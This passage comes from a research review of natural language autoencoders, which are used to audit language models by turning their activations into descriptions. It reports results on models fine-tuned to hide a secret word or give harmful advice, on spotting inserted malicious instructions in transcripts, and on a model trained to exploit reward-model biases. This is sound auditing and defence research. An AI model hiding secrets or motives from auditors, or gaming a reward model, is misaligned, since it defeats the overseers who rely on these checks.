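For three of the four models, the NLA carried over with little or no loss. Llama's activations had shifted the most, but its NLA also lost more FVE than the others for the same amount of shift. Heavier retraining can make an NLA useless. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B did not work on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had changed too much after training on more than 5 trillion additional tokens of mostly code. Measuring the shift takes little compute, so an auditor can do it before relying on an existing NLA.

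To find out what fine-tuning changed, the researchers run the same text through the model before and after fine-tuning, subtract one activation from the other, and give the difference to the verbalizer. This works only if the verbalizer can meaningfully describe sums and differences of activations, which its training doesn't require. The researchers tested this with word analogies. For example, the activation for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should produce a description that mentions "queen". Across about 30,000 such combinations, the descriptions named the right word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

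For most Taboo models, differences from the original model revealed the secret word. The best places to look were often the system prompt and the formatting tokens before the user's message. The activations there are the same whatever the user writes, so an auditor may be able to find the secret without designing a prompt or letting the model respond. On models fine-tuned to give harmful advice, the NLA did worse than the Activation Difference Lens.

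Further training on differences helped with Qwen2.5-7B much more than with Gemma-3-12B. The researchers rewarded descriptions for naming the secret words of six Taboo models, then tested the NLA on other Taboo models. The share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen, and wrong secret words remained rare. For Gemma, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. Qwen's descriptions also became less likely to mention that the model was hiding something, so an auditor who didn't know there was a secret might prefer the NLA without this further training.

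Torrielli and colleagues, an overlapping group, used Taboo models to rule out text inversion. They gave identical text to three versions of the same original model, whose secret words were "moon", "ship" and "snow". The text contained none of these words. The descriptions mentioned the version's own secret at 12% to 25% of the positions and another version's secret at 2.8% at most. Since the text was the same, the difference must come from the activations. This is some of the best evidence from outside Anthropic that NLAs can reveal something a reader of the text couldn't know, though a single planted word is much simpler than a hidden motive.

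The same study examined which token positions are worth reading. Most descriptions were irrelevant to what the auditor was looking for, except in one dataset where nearly every prompt was about protecting an access code. In transcripts with an inserted malicious instruction, descriptions were 13 to 66 times as likely to mention the threat at tokens inside the instruction as outside it. A simple model that used only a token's place in the chat format usually chose better positions than measures taken from the target model's computation. On three of the four datasets, reading only the 5% of positions it chose was almost as likely to turn up a relevant description as reading every position. This method might also improve on the 50 random tokens used in the awareness measurements, but nobody seems to have tried it there.

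The main studies of the template lens and the oracle lens report no comparable audits. Gurnee et al. and Gong et al. tested whether these lenses find hidden words and whether swapping a template changes an answer. The readouts on the blackmail and buggy-code prompts are selected examples. A fair comparison could have the same agent audit the model trained to exploit reward-model biases, using each instrument in turn. The template lens would need "reward model" on its list, which would give away part of the answer, but the oracle lens could propose the phrase without that hint.
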